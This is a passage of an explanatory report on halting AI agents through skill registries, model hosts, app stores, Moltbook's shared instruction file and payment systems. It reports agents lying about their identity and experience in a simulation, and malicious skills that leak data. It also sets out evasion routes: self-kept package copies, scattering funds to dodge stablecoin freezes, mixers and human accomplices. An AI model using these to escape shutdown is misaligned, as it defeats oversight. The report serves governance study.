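The second figure is the bigger problem for a large registry. Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 skills from ClawHub. If 1% of them were malicious, a scanner with these error rates would catch about 810, miss about 40 and wrongly flag about 15,000. A registry that blocked everything the scanner flagged would lose a sixth of its harmless skills, and one that checked each flagged skill by hand would need a large staff. One scanner that ClawHub runs warns against installing 45.8% of the registry's skills, which gives users reason to ignore the warning.

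Many of the false alarms arose because a scanner flagged a skill for handling passwords without checking whether its job required that. Misses often occurred because the scanner detected the harmful instruction but rated it as minor, or because a later review stage dismissed it.

### Copies on other sites

A skill is a small folder of text, so anyone can republish it within minutes. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious listings on ClawHub, found that attackers uploaded the same skill under new names and from new accounts. A ban does little to stop an attacker who has another week-old account ready.

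A skill removed from a registry is often still available elsewhere, so nobody has to upload it again. Trend Micro examined a group of malicious skills that ClawHub had taken down and found their code still in the project's own GitHub repository. The skills had also remained available on two other catalogues, SkillsMP and skills.sh.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) explains that some catalogues gather their entries automatically from public code repositories, without a central check. Removing a skill from ClawHub therefore doesn't change what these catalogues list. SkillsMP now indexes over four million skill files, and Yang and colleagues report that it runs no scanner.

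These studies recorded where copies existed but not how long a removed skill took to return, so we can't tell whether ClawHub removes malicious skills faster than attackers replace them.

### What happens to an installed skill

According to *Skills CLI*, the manual for OpenClaw's skill commands, OpenClaw refuses to install or update a skill that ClawHub has blocked. A user who already has the skill must run a separate command to delete it, and the deletion takes effect on the agent's next turn. The manual describes no way for ClawHub to delete an installed skill remotely.

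Users can also bypass ClawHub by installing a skill from a code repository or a local folder. The block therefore protects people from installing a malicious skill by accident, but does little to stop an operator who wants one.

The closest thing to a recall is Clawdex, a tool from Koi that compares the skills on a user's machine with a list of known malicious ones. It can find a bad skill months after it was installed, but only for users who have chosen to install Clawdex.

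### Packages from npm and PyPI

Package registries work much like ClawHub but have operated for longer. npm can replace a harmful package with an empty one under the same name, so that nobody else can claim the name. PyPI can quarantine a project, which blocks installation while administrators investigate. Neither registry deletes anything from users' computers.

In September 2025, security researchers discovered that an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email, had begun secretly copying every message to an outside address. Its author soon deleted it from npm. Agents that already had the package could keep leaking their owners' email until somebody uninstalled it.

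Removing a package from a registry affects programs that download it each time they start. In March 2016 a programmer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line package, from npm. Programs already built with it kept running, but developers around the world could no longer build new versions. npm restored the package after about two and a half hours. Agents can have the same weakness, because many people start a local tool with a command that fetches its latest version from npm. If the tool has been removed, the command fails on a new machine, though a saved copy may be enough on a machine that has used the tool before.

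A package registry is therefore better at preventing new copies of an agent than at halting existing ones. If a self-sovereign agent rents a fresh server and installs itself from public packages, each missing package delays the new copy. The agent can avoid this delay by keeping its own copies of the packages, which take little space.

### Model weights

Hugging Face can disable a model's page, and the person who uploaded a model can delete it from the site. Neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded. Weights are data that a separate program reads, and it doesn't contact Hugging Face for permission to use them.

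Removing a popular model has achieved little in known cases. In June 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that its creator had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. By then, according to press reports, people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. Other users uploaded the same files again, including to Hugging Face.

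Restricting access from the start is not much safer if many people receive the files. Meta announced its first LLaMA model on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to all of them on a public message board.

People who download a model from a stranger can check that it is the real one by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code anyone can compute from the file, with the original's. The fingerprint changes if even one number in the weights is different, so a copy that matches is as good as one from Hugging Face.

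Removal can still slow new copying. Programs that run models often fetch the weights from Hugging Face by name when they start on a new machine, and those requests fail once the page is gone. Removal has more effect on larger models, because many hobbyists can store and share a 30-billion-parameter model, but fewer will keep a terabyte of weights online for others. An agent that already runs the model doesn't need a public copy, since it can send the weights from its old machine to the new one.

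Intervention is therefore most useful before many people have the file. After that, officials who want to halt an agent have to target the hardware it runs on or the services it uses.

### Instructions that agents fetch repeatedly

A publisher can keep control of an installed skill if the skill has the agent fetch further instructions from a server. One of the five skills that Unit 42 reported, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser. Each time someone used it, the agent first downloaded a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could edit that list to change what every agent with the skill recommended, without issuing an update.

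Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026, used a similar arrangement openly. The agents ran on their owners' machines, but most of what they did on Moltbook followed from a file on its server. OpenClaw has no central server between the user and the agent (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026, *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*), so no company could reach all these agents through OpenClaw.

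An owner joined Moltbook by installing its skill, which included an instruction for the agent to add an entry to its own list of recurring tasks. The agent was then supposed to fetch a file called heartbeat.md from moltbook.com and carry out the steps in it, such as reading the feed and writing a comment. It was supposed to do this about every four hours at first, and every 30 minutes from February 5.

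Moltbook's operator could therefore give new instructions to all its agents by editing one file. If the agents' visits were spread evenly, a third of them would have the new version within ten minutes and all of them within half an hour. The real response was probably less regular, since an earlier study cited by Weidener and colleagues found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the agents' posts.

#### Did the agents obey?

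*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared the agents' behavior before and after six changes to Moltbook's instruction files, which were identified from 41 archived snapshots. The study used 1.3 million posts from about 120,000 agents, collected over 40 days.

In the clearest case, from about March 1, the operator rewrote heartbeat.md and added an instruction not to post just because some time had passed. Posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 a day to 17,616. Advice had much less effect in a reference file than in the list of steps. For instance, agents mostly ignored a general suggestion to upvote good posts, but upvotes on comments rose by about a tenth after upvoting became part of the routine.

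Other changes are harder to interpret. On February 8 the operator limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. But a website can enforce such a limit by rejecting extra comments on its own server, so the fall doesn't prove that the agents followed the file. On February 14 the operator prohibited cryptocurrency promotion in the largest forum. The number of such posts fell by 83%, but their share of the forum fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% because the number of other posts also fell. After a February 25 change that was supposed to verify new posts, the number of posts more than doubled and the proportion of spam nearly doubled.

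Zerhoudi and colleagues had no comparison group of agents that kept the old instructions, and they had only four days of observations after the March rewrite. Their results are still reasonable evidence that changing a shared file can quickly change the behavior of many agents, though not always in the way the file's author intends.

Moltbook's operator has not shown that it can halt the agents, because it never told them to shut down. If heartbeat.md had been empty, the agents would presumably have stopped posting on Moltbook and carried on with their owners' other tasks. An order to end their own processes might have worked on some of them, but a model can refuse an instruction from a website, and an owner can restart the agent or delete the task-list entry that tells it to fetch heartbeat.md. A deliberately harmful agent would never have included that entry.

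#### Who else could edit the file

Anyone who took over Moltbook's server or domain name would have had the same access to the agents as its operator. The harm they could have done outweighs the good the operator could do, because OpenClaw agents often have access to their owners' files, messages and command line. An attacker could have told the agents to send their stored passwords to another server, and the order would have spread just as quickly. This was a realistic concern because the security researcher Gal Nagli had documented weaknesses in Moltbook's infrastructure, as Zerhoudi and colleagues note.

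The channel could also be misused without a break-in, since a new owner of the site would acquire it and a government could order the operator to use it. The Unit 42 report describes a skill called letssendit whose publisher abused this kind of influence. Agents that installed it put cryptocurrency into a shared pool, and the publisher planned to profit by buying a new token before the agents could.

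A safer design would separate the power to stop agents from the power to direct them. The agent's program, rather than its language model, could check a file that permits only two commands, pause and resume. An attacker who captured the file could interrupt the agents' work but not turn them against their owners. The program could also require a digital signature made with a key that isn't stored on the web server, so that an attacker who captured the server or the domain still couldn't issue commands. Requiring signatures from two independent organizations would make misuse even harder, but it would also slow the response.

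Even this design works only on agents whose owners leave the check in place. Apple, Google and Microsoft are in a stronger position because they already send signed updates to the devices that many agents run on.

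## App stores, browsers and operating systems

If the pump manufacturer's sales staff want to use the purchasing agent on their phones, they will probably get it from Apple's App Store or Google Play. Apple and Google also write the phones' operating systems, so they keep some control over the app after installation. Microsoft has similar powers on Windows computers, and browser makers have them over extensions, the small programs that people add to a browser.

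These companies have four main ways to intervene:

| Measure | Effect on new installations | Effect on a copy already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or remove an app | Nobody can get it from that store | It usually keeps working, without updates from the store |
| Revoke a developer's signing certificate, or the approval of one app | The device blocks it from opening | It may not open next time, but a running process may continue |
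| Disable a browser extension remotely | The browser won't install it | It stops once the browser receives the order |
| Withhold a permission | The app installs but can't read the screen or control other apps | It loses those abilities once an update or a changed setting removes the permission |

Only disabling an extension reliably halts an agent that is already running. Apple and Google have stronger tools for malware. Apple's *Mac app security enhancements* describes XProtect, a built-in Mac tool that can remove malware after it has run, and Google's Play Protect can disable harmful Android apps. But a legitimate agent that has started ordering the wrong pumps isn't malware, so these tools may not apply to it.

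### Refusing or removing an app

Apple reviews every app before it appears in the App Store. Rule 2.5.2 of its *App Review Guidelines* bars an app from reading or writing data outside its own area of the device, and from downloading code that changes what it or another app does. This is a problem for general-purpose agents, which often write a small program when they lack the right tool. In November 2025 Apple also began requiring apps to get the user's explicit permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI.

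Apple has used rule 2.5.2 against "vibe coding" apps, in which the user describes an app in ordinary words and a model writes the code. One of them, Anything, reached the App Store in November 2025, and people used it to publish thousands of apps. According to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026), Apple began blocking Anything's updates in December. The developers offered to show each new app in a web browser instead of inside Anything. Apple rejected that version too, and removed the app on March 26, 2026. According to a post by the developers, quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple reinstated the app and then removed it again a few days later. Apple also blocked updates to two similar apps, Replit and Vibecode.

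Apple replied, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple steps up crackdown on vibe coding apps*, that it objects to rule violations, not to vibe coding itself. *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, a developer's commentary, asks why Apple had approved the apps if they broke longstanding rules. Either the reviewers missed the problem or Apple changed how it applies the rule. Either way, the app Anything was on sale for about four months before Apple acted.

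Apple may soon allow AI agents in the App Store. In May 2026, MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Apple was designing a way to do this. Engadget's *Apple may open up the App Store to agentic AI* adds that Apple wanted to prevent accidents like those of some OpenClaw users, whose agents deleted all their emails.

Developers can also hide an app's real purpose from reviewers. In November 2026, Apple removed 19 apps that concealed sexually abusive deepfake tools behind ordinary features. They belonged to a network of hundreds of AI apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026). Apple had tightened its rules against such "bait-and-switch" apps on October 16, according to Mendes's *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (2026). Agents are even harder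 to review, because the developer can change the model or instructions on a server after Apple has approved the app.

### Revoking a signature

On a Mac, people can install apps from the internet, but Apple still checks most of them. The developer signs the app with a certificate, a file that links the app to the developer's identity, and sends it to Apple. In a process called notarization, Apple scans the app for known malware and issues a ticket. When someone first opens the app, a part of macOS called Gatekeeper checks the signature and the ticket.

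Apple's *Notarization* explains that Apple can withdraw its approval of an app by issuing a revocation ticket containing the app's digital fingerprint. Macs regularly check for new tickets in the background, which Apple describes as faster than its ordinary malware updates. A developer can get around the ticket by altering the file, so Apple would do better to revoke a dishonest developer's certificate, which affects everything signed with it.

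The clearest case involving agents concerns the certificate for OpenAI's Mac apps, which include the coding agent Codex and the browser Atlas. On March 31, 2026, attackers put malicious code into Axios, a programming library, and an automated process at OpenAI downloaded it while handling the certificate. OpenAI judged that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but decided to revoke it anyway (*Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise*, 2026).

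OpenAI scheduled the revocation for May 8, 38 days after the attack, to give customers time to update. Until then, it arranged for Apple to stop notarizing new software signed with the old certificate, and promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse. OpenAI said both that macOS would block old versions from launching and that it might block only new downloads and first-time launches. Neither kind of block would end a Codex process that was already running. Customers could install a new version within minutes, and Codex on Windows and Linux was unaffected. AppleInsider's *Another OpenAI hack puts ChatGPT Mac users on an update deadline* reports that a further security incident led OpenAI to replace its certificates again, with a deadline of June 12.

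Revocation can be harsher on iPhones. In January 2019 Apple revoked the certificate that Facebook used for its employees' internal apps, because Facebook had also used it to distribute a data-collecting app to the public. The internal apps stopped working on employees' phones until Apple restored the certificate the next day. The pump manufacturer would depend on a similar certificate if it distributed the purchasing agent to its staff as a private company app.

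Mistakes do a lot of harm when they reach every device at once. In August 2020 The Eclectic Light Company, a website about Macs, criticized Apple's "kill switch" after macOS showed people a warning that an app they used daily would damage their computers.

### Disabling a browser extension

Some agents are browser extensions, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, which reads web pages and clicks on them for the user. Google's Chrome browser regularly downloads a list of prohibited extensions and switches off any that are installed. In February 2021 Google used this to disable The Great Suspender, a tab manager whose new owner had added malicious code, without its roughly two million users having to do anything.

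Google can also disable extensions that aren't malicious. In 2025 it finished disabling extensions built to an older standard, including the popular ad blocker uBlock Origin. Google cited security and privacy, while critics pointed out that it makes most of its money from advertising. The newer standard requires an extension to include all its code in the package that Google reviews. A model's replies don't count as code under this rule, so an agent extension can still take its instructions from a remote server.

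An operator can avoid Chrome's list by using another browser, or by running the agent as a separate program that controls the browser through a tool such as Playwright. In Atlas, the agent is part of the browser, so there is no extension to disable.

### Withholding permissions

An agent that works entirely through a phone's screen needs to read the screen and press buttons in other apps. On Android, an app can do both through the AccessibilityService API, which is meant for screen readers and other aids for people with disabilities.

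Since January 28, 2026, Google Play's rules have expressly prohibited apps from using Android's AccessibilityService API to plan and carry out actions autonomously. Google's *Preview* of the change presents it as a clarification of existing rules. Google's reasons are that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. According to Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, an app may still follow a fixed script written by a person, such as always silencing the phone at a certain hour. Verified disability aids are exempt, but general assistants are not, even if they help some disabled people. A developer who conceals what an app does with the API can lose the app's listing or their account.

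XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* reports that Google tried to restrict the interface in 2017 and gave up after developers objected. The current ban is a store rule, so it doesn't apply to apps installed from elsewhere. Android requires extra steps before such an app can use the interface, but a determined user can complete them.

Microsoft has started to build similar controls into Windows. In October 2025 it announced that agents using Windows' new agent features would need a digital signature, so that Microsoft could revoke and block malicious ones. Those agents would also run under a separate account with limited access to the user's files. An ordinary program that doesn't use these features still runs under the user's own account and can open most of the files the user can.

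An agent that loses a permission can no longer take some actions, but its process keeps running. The purchasing agent, for example, could no longer tap through a courier's app but could still message sellers over the internet.

### Phones, laptops and servers

The same agent can be easy to remove from a phone and nearly impossible for Apple, Google or Microsoft to remove from a server.

On an iPhone, Apple decides which apps most people can install and what each app can reach. Mac owners have more freedom. Gatekeeper blocks unapproved apps by default, but users can override it, and organizations can turn it off. An employer can also prevent staff from overriding Gatekeeper on laptops it manages centrally, which may be more effective against an unwanted agent than anything Apple does.

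OpenClaw mostly avoids these checks. People usually install it with a command that fetches the code from npm or GitHub, and macOS doesn't give files fetched this way the check it gives apps downloaded in a browser. The Eclectic Light Company notes that developers can have command-line tools notarized, which would let Apple block them later. But OpenClaw consists largely of scripts that run inside Node.js, a general-purpose program with its own valid signature. Blocking Node.js would stop OpenClaw along with a great deal of unrelated software.

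Businesses usually run their always-on programs on rented Linux servers, where no app store or Gatekeeper check can block an agent. The hosting company and the model provider can still stop it.

A phone app may also be just a way to send instructions to an agent that runs elsewhere. Many OpenClaw users message their agents through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram while the agents run on computers at home. Removing the phone app could make matters worse, because it would cut the owner off from the agent but leave the agent running.

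### Sideloading and the Digital Markets Act

Android has long allowed sideloading, which means installing apps from outside the official store. In August 2025 Google announced that Android phones with its services would require all apps, including sideloaded ones, to come from identified developers, beginning in four countries in September 2026. After objections, Google promised to let experienced users install apps from unidentified developers if they accepted the risk. Identification would help Google block every app from a developer who had distributed a harmful agent, though the developer could still run the agent on a laptop.

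The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest technology platforms, forced Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in 2024. Japan has a similar law. By June 2026 Apple had replaced the references to the EU and Japan in its guidelines with wording about "some markets and certain platforms", according to ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026).

Apple keeps some control under these laws because iPhone apps from other stores still need its notarization, and it applies rule 2.5.2 to them too. If Apple rejects an agent for downloading code, Europeans therefore can't simply get it from another store. Apple recommends the open web to developers who dislike its rules.

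The DMA may have a larger effect on permissions. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants access to 11 Android features. One is screen automation, which lets an assistant operate other apps in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* says Google had reserved screen automation for its own services, such as its assistant Gemini. Google must open most of the features throughout Android, free of charge, by August 1, 2027.

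Google can still limit five of the most sensitive features, including screen automation, to assistants that meet privacy and security conditions. Google and independent organizations will certify which assistants qualify. Google must publish the final conditions by May 1, 2027, and applicants must get an answer within four weeks.

Google has a new way to restrict an agent after installation. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) reports that Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause immediate harm to users. A suspended assistant could still answer questions but not order food through another app. The article objects that the decision doesn't define how strong the evidence must be, and that Google approves the certifiers and chooses who hears appeals. It also mentions that Play Protect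 has wrongly flagged apps.

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would withhold Siri AI, its new assistant, from iPhones and iPads in the EU when it released that year's new software. Apple argues in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators would make it give any rival assistant the power to read messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user's continued supervision. Apple had proposed giving rivals the same features over 18 months through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, but the Commission rejected the plan. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, replied that Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards.

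European Mac owners do get Siri AI, so Apple's dispute with the Commission is only about phones and tablets, where Apple has the most control. On computers, people can already install almost any agent they like.

### Safety or commerce?

Apple and Google can protect a very large number of people. The App Store has more than a billion users, and the European Commission estimates that about 60% of Europeans with a mobile phone use Android. If a popular phone agent began sending its owners' passwords to criminals, removing it from the app stores would protect most potential victims, because they would never look for another way to install it. Revoking its signature might also protect many people who already have it.

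The same measures would hardly hinder the ShinyHunters affiliates or OpenAI's July agents, because none of them needed an app store. Someone who wants to run a harmful agent will choose a computer that runs software without a store's approval.

Apple and Google also have money at stake. Both sell or promote their own assistants, and Apple earns commission on many App Store sales. Dataconomy, citing The Information, reports that vibe coding tools could spread malware and could also threaten that revenue by letting people create apps that bypass the store. Google prohibited other developers' apps from controlling the screen autonomously, while Gemini could do so through a feature closed to rivals.

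The companies reply that the danger is real and that their own assistants work under tighter controls. Apple cites research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos and to change files. That is a good reason to restrict what agents can do, but it applies to Siri and Gemini too, since a malicious message can mislead any company's model. Google's best defense is that an accessibility app can act on the user's real screen, whereas Google's own feature works in a separate window that the operating system controls. That justifies making rivals use the safer feature, but Google did not let them use it until the Commission ordered it to.

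Apple's treatment of the app Anything is harder to judge. Unreviewed code is a risk on a phone. But Apple rejected the version that would have moved the previews to a browser, even though Apple recommends the web to developers who can't accept its rules. Without Apple's full reasons, outsiders can't tell whether Apple was protecting users or its store.

Removal can also cost an agent's developer income. In most countries, Apple requires apps to sell digital features through its own payment system, so a removed app can't sign up new subscribers through Apple. An agent that takes cards on a website or holds cryptocurrency can get paid without Apple, but it still needs a bank, a card company or an exchange.

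## Payments: bank accounts, exchanges and stablecoins

The manufacturer's bank can decline any payment the purchasing agent attempts, and the manufacturer can cancel the agent's card. But the agent keeps running, because the manufacturer still pays for its model and server. Cutting off money halts an agent only if the agent has to pay those bills itself.

Suppose the manufacturer closes down and nobody switches the agent off. The agent starts selling technical drawings to strangers and pays its suppliers with what it earns. Its money passes through up to four steps:

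| Step | Who can refuse or freeze | How the agent can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Earning | The client, the freelance marketplace, the payment company | Find other clients, or sell for cryptocurrency |
| Holding the money | The bank, a company that keeps the wallet's keys, a stablecoin's issuer | Keep its own keys and hold a coin that has no issuer |
| Converting it to or from ordinary currency | The exchange, and the bank it works with | Use a less careful exchange, or avoid ordinary currency |
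| Paying for the model and server | The supplier, the card company | Find a supplier that accepts cryptocurrency |

Cutting off an agent's income does not halt it immediately. An agent that has saved $3,000 and spends $30 a day can run for 100 days without earning anything. If somebody freezes the savings as well, the agent lasts only until its prepaid credit runs out.

### What an agent has to earn

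Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when it meets a break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. C_inf is the cost of running the model, C_tool the cost of outside tools and paid APIs, and C_cloud the cost of servers and storage. C_tx is the cost of cryptocurrency transaction fees, and C_retry is the money wasted on failures and repeated attempts.

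In April 2026, Qu and colleagues doubted that agents could reliably earn this much. They cited the Remote Labor Index (RLI), on which the best agent had completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. That score is now far out of date.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale Labs built the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* from 240 real projects by freelancers on the Upwork marketplace, in fields such as 3D modeling, architecture, video and data analysis. Trained evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

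Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 scored 15.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) lists the next best models as Claude Opus 5.5, at 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 20.8%.

#### The sum at current prices

Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. If a drawing takes 4 million input tokens and 450,000 output tokens, the model costs $50. If the agent also spends $3 on tools, $4 on servers and $1 on transaction fees, each attempt costs $58.

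At a success rate of 41.3%, the agent needs about 2.4 attempts for each drawing that a client accepts. The failed attempts add about $82 (C_retry), so an accepted drawing costs about $140. The median project in the index paid $200, and the average was $632.60. The table uses the same $58 for all three scores, although the models' real prices differed.

| Best score | Cost per accepted project | Result on a $200 project | Result on a $632.60 project |
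|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (2025) | $2,320 | $2,120 loss | $1,687 loss |
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | $367 | $167 loss | $266 gain |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | $140 | $60 gain | $492 gain |

The agent's profit depends heavily on how much the model has to read and write. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models it tested. On a different set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). If the model cost $150 per attempt, an accepted drawing would cost about $383, and the agent would lose money on the median project but still profit on average.

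The best models can therefore probably do enough freelance work to cover their costs, if somebody hires and pays them. But these models are hosted, so Anthropic can cut off an agent that relies on Fable 5.2 for income by closing its account. Scale Labs' leaderboard, which still had Fable 5 in first place, listed no open-weight models.

#### Agents that have tried to earn a living

An agent on the index is given its projects, so it doesn't have to find customers or collect payment, and the benchmark leaves out work that requires talking to the client. Other employers may also be harder to please. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

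People who have let agents look for income report small sums. The blog samiopenlife, written from an agent's point of view, describes spending $2,370 over 79 days and earning $50. One publishing platform suspended the agent's account without giving a reason. A marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and another never produced a job. All five of its sources of income failed within 40 days. In *My AI Agent Finally Made Money*, a developer says an agent running on a Claude Sonnet model took 41 days and more than 200 runs to earn its first $6.74.

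In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra tested whether two AI agents could earn money to keep running in a simulated world, where a language model invented the websites' replies. Chopra told them that they would "die" if they ran out of tokens, and that each $100 they deposited in a bitcoin wallet would buy a million more. Neither earned anything. One applied for a $120 spreadsheet job, claiming work experience it didn't have, and submitted answers to a small task for a possible $10 tip. Both suspected they were in a simulation, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they would do outside one.

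Other cases make it more plausible that an agent could support itself. Qu and colleagues mention one that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week, so such an agent could just break even. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) estimates just under $6 an hour for that model, or about $1,000 a week. Enterprise DNA relays a claim that an abandoned agent supported itself for months, but the only source is a thread on X.

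None of these reports is a controlled study, and several involve models much weaker than Fable 5.2. Still, the agent on samiopenlife lost its income mainly because platforms suspended it or customers never came, and a better model would solve only part of that. The platforms that cut off its earnings were not trying to halt it.

### Banks and cards need a customer with a name

A client who wants a technical drawing usually expects to pay by card or bank transfer, but the agent can't accept either in its own name. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) points out that banks ask for government identification and that card networks expect a business to have a legal registration and a tax number. A shell company doesn't solve this, because it still needs human directors or owners.

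Ordinary payment systems also work poorly for small purchases. Xu gives a typical processing fee of 30 cents plus a percentage, while an agent might owe a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model. Suppliers can avoid this problem by selling credit in advance, as most model providers do, but the agent still needs a way to buy the credit.

Xu concludes that agents should use blockchains, where anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can send and receive money without a bank's identity check. This also removes the party a court could most easily order to stop the payments, which Xu considers an advantage.

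### On-ramps and off-ramps

An on-ramp is a service that exchanges ordinary money for cryptocurrency, and an off-ramp exchanges it back. Large exchanges such as Coinbase do both. The agent needs an on-ramp if its clients pay in dollars and its server company wants cryptocurrency, and an off-ramp if its clients pay in cryptocurrency and the server company wants dollars.

A regulated exchange runs know-your-customer checks like those of a strict cloud host, and also screens new customers against sanctions lists. It links the account to a bank account, normally in the same name. It monitors the customer's transactions and reports suspicious ones to the authorities. It can freeze the account within minutes, on its own initiative or by court order.

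American law puts these duties on exchanges but not on people who spend their own coins. Allen and colleagues trace this to 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, which classed exchangers and administrators of virtual currency, but not ordinary users, as money transmitters. An agent therefore faces no identity check when it pays a supplier directly from its own wallet.

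Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, write that control is sometimes possible at the ramps and through custodial wallets, in which a company keeps the customer's keys and can refuse to use them. They also list ways an agent can get around these controls. It can choose an exchange that enforces its rules poorly or operates from a country that has no such rules, and it can use a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to hide where each payment came from.

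An agent can also lie about its identity. In Chopra's simulation, a website for paid tasks asked for a real identity, and one agent made up a name, birth date, American address and phone number. Invented details wouldn't satisfy an exchange that compares a passport with a live photograph, and the models in the 2025 *RepliBench* tests struggled with such checks, but a human accomplice could pass them for the agent.

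However, investigators may be able to identify an agent's accomplices when they cash out. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy of an agent keeps its own wallet and sends part of its surplus to a wallet it shares with its developer. The developer can't stop the copies by emptying the shared wallet. But to spend the profits in a shop, the developer will probably have to send the money through an off-ramp, where investigators can learn the developer's name.

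### Stablecoins and the power to freeze them

The price of bitcoin can fall 10% in a day, which is a problem for an agent with bills in dollars. Stablecoins avoid this. They are tokens that a company issues on a blockchain and promises to redeem, usually for one dollar each. The largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC.

The issuer's smart contract records how many tokens each address holds. It also includes a deny-list and blocks transfers from any address the issuer adds to the list. The agent still has its key and can see its balance, but it can't spend the tokens. The issuer doesn't need to know who owns the address or where the agent is running.

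Issuers often freeze tokens. Between 2023 and 2025, Tether froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses and Circle froze about $109 million at 372, according to the analytics company AMLBot. Tether's coin is much larger, and Tether acts more readily on informal police requests, while Circle generally waits for a legal order. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to a victim or the authorities.

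The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to have the technical means to seize, freeze, destroy or block their coins, and to use them when they receive a lawful order that specifies the coins or accounts. American exchanges may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless that issuer also obeys such orders. The Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

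#### How an agent could escape a freeze

A freeze affects only the funds at the address when it takes effect. Creating a new address is free, so the agent could spread its $3,000 over a hundred of them. Investigators can follow transfers between addresses because the blockchain is public, but they have to trace the money faster than the agent moves it.

Tether has sometimes been slow to freeze USDT. On the two main blockchains that carry the coin, Tether had to propose a freeze in one transaction and confirm it in another, and anyone could see the proposal. AMLBot reported in May 2025 that owners had moved about $78 million out between the two transactions, which in one case were 44 minutes apart. A program that watches the blockchain could react within seconds by exchanging its USDT for another coin through a smart contract.

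Even so, Marino and Juels note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers, which they take as a sign that freezing has limits. Launderers presumably accept some losses. An agent with a few days' savings is less able to absorb them, since losing one large balance could leave it unable to pay for its model.

### Coins that no issuer can freeze

Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, have no issuer with a deny-list. Marino and Juels explain that nobody can block or reverse a payment without controlling a majority of the computers that run the network. If the agent holds its own keys, no company can take its coins.

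In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer made of smart contracts on Ethereum. Circle, which issues USDC, froze about $75,000 of it at the mixer's addresses, but the contracts kept running and people could still withdraw their ether. A federal appeals court later held that the Treasury couldn't sanction contracts that nobody owns or can change, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

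The same protection makes an agent's mistakes permanent. Marino and Juels report that an OpenClaw agent, Lobstar Wilde, mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 in ether. A bank could have questioned either payment or tried to recover it. Marino and Juels propose kill switches for smart contracts that agents create, and fraud detection designed to recognize agents' transactions, but both work only if people choose to install them.

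An agent can store its money in bitcoin, but it still needs a supplier that accepts bitcoin. Qu and colleagues mention that the model-routing service OpenRouter and some cloud companies take cryptocurrency.

### Payment systems built for agents

Several companies have designed ways for agents to pay, and the designs differ in whether anyone has to know who is behind the agent.

#### x402

Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a reply that the web's designers reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used. If the drawing agent wants data from a paid website, the exchange goes like this:

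1. The agent requests the data.
2. The website replies with the 402 code, a price, the coins it accepts and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment, often in USDC, and repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. The website checks the payment and collects it on the blockchain, either by itself or through a company called a facilitator.
5. The website sends the data.

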